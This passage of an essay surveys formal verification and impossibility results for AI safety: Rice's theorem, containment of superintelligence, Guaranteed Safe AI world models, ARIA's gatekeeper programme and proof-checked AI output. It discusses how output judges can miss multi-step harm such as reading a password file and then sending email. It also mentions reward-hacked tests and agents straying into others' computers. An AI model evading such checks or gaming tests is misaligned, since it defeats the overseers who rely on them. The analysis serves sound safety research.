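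Even for ACAS Xu, one of the written properties turned out to be wrong. It required that the advice that no manoeuvre is needed should never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later concluded that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft already turning may continue to turn.

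Even the set of inputs is often hard to define. For example, nobody can write a formula for every photograph of a road with a car 20 metres ahead. One of the competition's tests uses a second network to generate the pictures from the distance and four other numbers. The verifier has to prove that a classifier estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can produce from a small range of those numbers. This replaces thousands of pixels with five numbers, but the proof doesn't cover real roads that the generator can't depict.

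Language raises a similar difficulty. The chatbot filters in the competition classify sentences after a language model has turned each one into 30 numbers. To represent the possible rewordings of a sentence, the designers took a sample of them and drew the smallest box that contained their numbers. The proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't check how the language model produced the numbers.

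Großmann raises another problem with treating "unintended" as a property to check. Unless developers decide what they intend before they see the outcome, they can call almost any harmful result unintended. Pomerleau could have used a verifier to check whether removing the grass would change the steering, but he didn't suspect the grass until the Humvee had swerved.

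## Do the impossibility theorems rule out guarantees altogether?

Proving something about a large network may take an impractical amount of time, but the network has fixed weights and finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a verifier would eventually finish. But some questions about programs in general are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program, however long it runs. Several papers apply this result to AI, and they disagree about whether it leaves room for any guarantee of safety.

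### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no checker can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the checker's output is yes and stops if the output is no. When Contrary receives its own text, the checker's output is wrong either way, so the checker can't exist.

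Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and has to block any that would ever "open the safe", which stands for some forbidden action. Given any program T and input I, someone can write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, without letting it affect anything outside.
2. If T stops, open the safe.

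The new program opens the safe exactly when T stops. A gatekeeper that judged every program correctly would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The property has to depend on what the program does and not on how its code is written, and some programs must have it while others lack it. The proof is similar. A program that runs forever without doing anything either has the property or lacks it. Suppose it lacks it, and choose a program Q that has it. Now write a program that first runs T on I, and then does whatever Q would do. If T stops, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. If T never stops, the new program does nothing and lacks it. Anyone who could decide the property for all programs could then decide whether T stops. (If the program that does nothing has the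 property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.)

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but we can still prove that some particular programs are safe. A program that loads the number 7, returns it and stops will never open the safe, as anyone can see by reading it. A checker can also avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks extra code before it runs inside an operating system's kernel, works this way.

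Such a checker always rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A checker that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, because the program would then open the safe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. Another program in the paper goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It passed a test of a million steps, but certifying it would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do since the eighteenth century.

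### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the same reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They assume such a machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. No procedure can predict harm for every program and input, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

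This argument can apply even to a single, fixed system. An agent that runs any code its users supply is one program, but what it does depends on that code, and no procedure can predict its behaviour for every piece of code.

The weak point of the impossibility argument is its requirement that a controller allow everything harmless. A controller that blocks whatever it can't show to be harmless would contain the machine in the ordinary sense, though it would also block some useful actions. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train scheduling software, but they argue that a machine under such restrictions couldn't help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem.

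### Building from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but argue that developers should build systems that are safe by design instead of trying to check whether arbitrary systems are safe. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all with the property. For example, one layer of a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so a network with any finite number of layers also stops.

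Loops complicate this. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers set a maximum length. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which they call tractable, but one computer running a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to reach it.

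Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed harmless one. Every output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm caused by several outputs together. An assistant might read a password file in one step and send an email in another, and each step could be acceptable by itself.

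### What happens when the system changes?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that a certificate for a fixed system doesn't cover what the system becomes after it rewrites itself. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next version is safe exactly if this one is" and proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the property holds. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

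This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, the desired property is that a program gives an answer for every input, and each modification produces a version that answers at most one input. Any program with the property therefore loses it when modified, so if a system is known to have the property, predicting whether it will survive the next modification is trivial. The theorem holds here only because no algorithm can tell which programs have the property in the first place.

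For some other modifications, prediction is impossible. Suppose a harmless program stores the text of another program, T, and its next version will run T and then, if T finishes, open the safe. Even if we know the current version is harmless, no method can predict for every T whether the next version will be.

However, nobody has to accept an unpredictable update. Suppose developers prove the first version safe, and a fixed checker outside the system's control accepts a new version only if it has a valid safety proof. Every later version is then safe too, however often the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita denies that a chain of separate certificates amounts to a lasting one, but it does if no version can run without a certificate. The drawback is that the checker also rejects safe updates that nobody has proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that restricting a system to a small set of permitted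 modifications can avoid the theorem, and that no theorem can settle how a particular system will behave.

### How much of this applies to trained systems?

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory. A single pass through a trained network takes a fixed number of steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem becomes more relevant when an agent writes and runs its own code, but the operator can limit how long that code runs.

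A time limit makes every question about the code decidable, though not necessarily quick to answer. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly predicts what programs do in their first *T* steps must take roughly *T* steps on some of them. Otherwise a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, all within *T* steps. In the worst case, a perfect check is therefore not much faster than running the program in an isolated environment and watching it.

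Programs like this are rare among randomly generated ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the set. Tests of at least 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. But trained systems are not random programs, and a search that rewards passing a test can find programs that the test misses, as happened with Ofria's self-copying programs.

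Großmann argues that guarantees are generally unavailable for open-ended use, even when developers have stated exactly what they want. Großmann acknowledges that undecidability results concern the worst case, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case too.

Its most persuasive examples have little to do with undecidability. In one, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same kind of help becomes dangerous. No proof could have accounted for a pathogen that didn't exist yet. This is a good argument against guaranteeing that a system will never contribute to harm, but it doesn't count against narrower guarantees, such as that an agent opens only the files on an approved list.

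### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the outside world in the proof. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

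Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a water tank 10 metres deep. In the world model, the pump raises the water by at most 1 metre a minute and rain raises it by at most 0.5. An outlet lowers it by at least 0.5 metres a minute whenever the tank is more than half full. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The designers add a rule that switches the pump off above 9 metres, whatever command the AI system sends.

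If the level starts at 9 metres or below, then after a minute it is at most 9 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 10. Above 9 metres the pump is off, and the outlet removes at least as much as the rain adds, so the level can't rise. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI system has learned. But if a storm adds 2 metres a minute, the level could reach 9 + 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 11.5. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply, because it assumes that rain adds at most 0.5 metres a minute.

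Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theoretical understanding later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

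#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only programming errors. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

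Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson gives the example of proving that a new virus is harmless to humans. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear. Modellers would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. In 2024, a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

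A reader replied that the proposals Dickson criticises include much narrower guarantees, for example that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated body. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

The first reply works for devices with a narrow job. The second is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem of the world model. If the model of the water tank leaves out storms, a calculated probability of overflow will be wrong, just as the proof was. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the framework moves the problem to whether the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

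People may be the hardest thing to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, says the proposal is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology cautious enough for a proof. The designers of the water tank could assume more rain, but it's much less clear what the equivalent would be for every way a conversation might influence someone.

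#### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme to develop these ideas, initially under Dalrymple. ARIA planned to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical guarantees working in the physical world, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so paying for specialised models no longer made sense. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for them into tools for writing and checking proofs.

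The programme later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Projects already under way continued. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to areas such as energy and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

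Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is much easier to model precisely than a patient's. An earlier American project verified important parts of a helicopter's software, which then withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Such proofs used to take people an enormous amount of work, but Ammann expects AI to do most of it.

### Checking the output instead of the learner

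If an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program is correct, a much simpler program can check the proof, so nobody has to verify the AI system itself.

The clearest example comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

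for any whole number *n* greater than 2. AI agents wrote the proof, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Nobody had verified the inner workings of the networks behind these agents, and they may have learned any number of unintended lessons.

Flaws in a neural network that writes proofs can't get a false theorem past a correct proof checker. A computer-checked proof consists of very small steps. For example, if earlier lines establish "A" and "if A, then B", the next line may be "B". The checker confirms that every line is either an accepted axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and it rejects the proof if any line fails this test. The network's flaws can still waste time or stop it from finding a proof.

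A similar program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and open the safe if it found one. As with the Goldbach program, no number of passed tests would show that it was safe. But the proof of the theorem shows that it will never open the safe. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because no method can find such a proof for every safe program.

The example also counters another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that an adequate supervisor of a general AI system would itself have to be a general AI system, and so would need its own supervisor. A proof checker is far less capable than the networks that wrote the proof, but it can still check the proof because the networks have to supply the evidence.

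#### What the method needs

The check has to be easy. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it only means going through it line by line. Ammann hopes to divide the work in a similar way for machines controlled by neural networks. To prove that such a machine settles down safely, engineers look for a quantity that always falls until the machine settles, as a marble's height does when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl of honey. Finding a suitable quantity is hard, but a network can propose one, and checking it is much easier. The check relies on equations for how the machine moves, so it still needs a world model.

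The check also has to be complete. The test that accepted GenProg's empty list should also have checked that the output contained exactly the same items as the input. Dalrymple says in ARIA's interview that a proof checker is much harder to reward-hack than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover all cases.

Finally, the theorem has to mean what people think it means. If Fermat's theorem allowed zero, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A worse mistake would be to define "positive" so that no number qualified, because the theorem would then be trivially true and the checker would accept a very short proof of it. Someone therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. This is easy for Fermat's theorem because the statement is one line about whole numbers, however long the proof is. A specification for a large piece of software can be much longer,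 and Ammann expects people will have to concentrate their checking on the specification.

Even a perfect check covers only the output. A correct proof of Fermat's theorem would be no evidence that the agents had stayed out of other organisations' computers while writing it.

#### Tasks without such a check

For many tasks, a program can cheaply check part of what matters but not the rest:

| Output | Easy to check | Hard to check |
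|---|---|---|
| An insulin dose | It is below a set limit | It is right for this patient today |
| A reading of a chest X-ray | It is a probability between 0 and 1 | The patient has pneumonia |
| A summary of a report | It has fewer than 200 words | It leaves out nothing important |
| A reply to an upset user | It contains no banned phrases | It does the user good |

The easy checks are still useful. A limit on insulin doses prevents the worst overdoses even if nobody understands the network that chooses them. Developers can also turn some requirements into ones that are easier to check. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring a program to do something observable, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because a finite record can prove that the program did it.

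An output can pass every obvious check and still cause harm. Großmann imagines a model that builds a secure chat application and is not allowed to attack software. It finds an unknown flaw in a widely used library and writes its code to avoid the faulty function. The code works and attacks nothing, but the odd workaround could show a careful reader where the flaw is.

In other cases, a complete check would be as hard as the task itself. A simple program could have checked that each steering command from Pomerleau's network was within the Humvee's turning range. But to check that a command would keep the Humvee on the road, the program would have needed to know where the road was, which is what Pomerleau was trying to teach the network.
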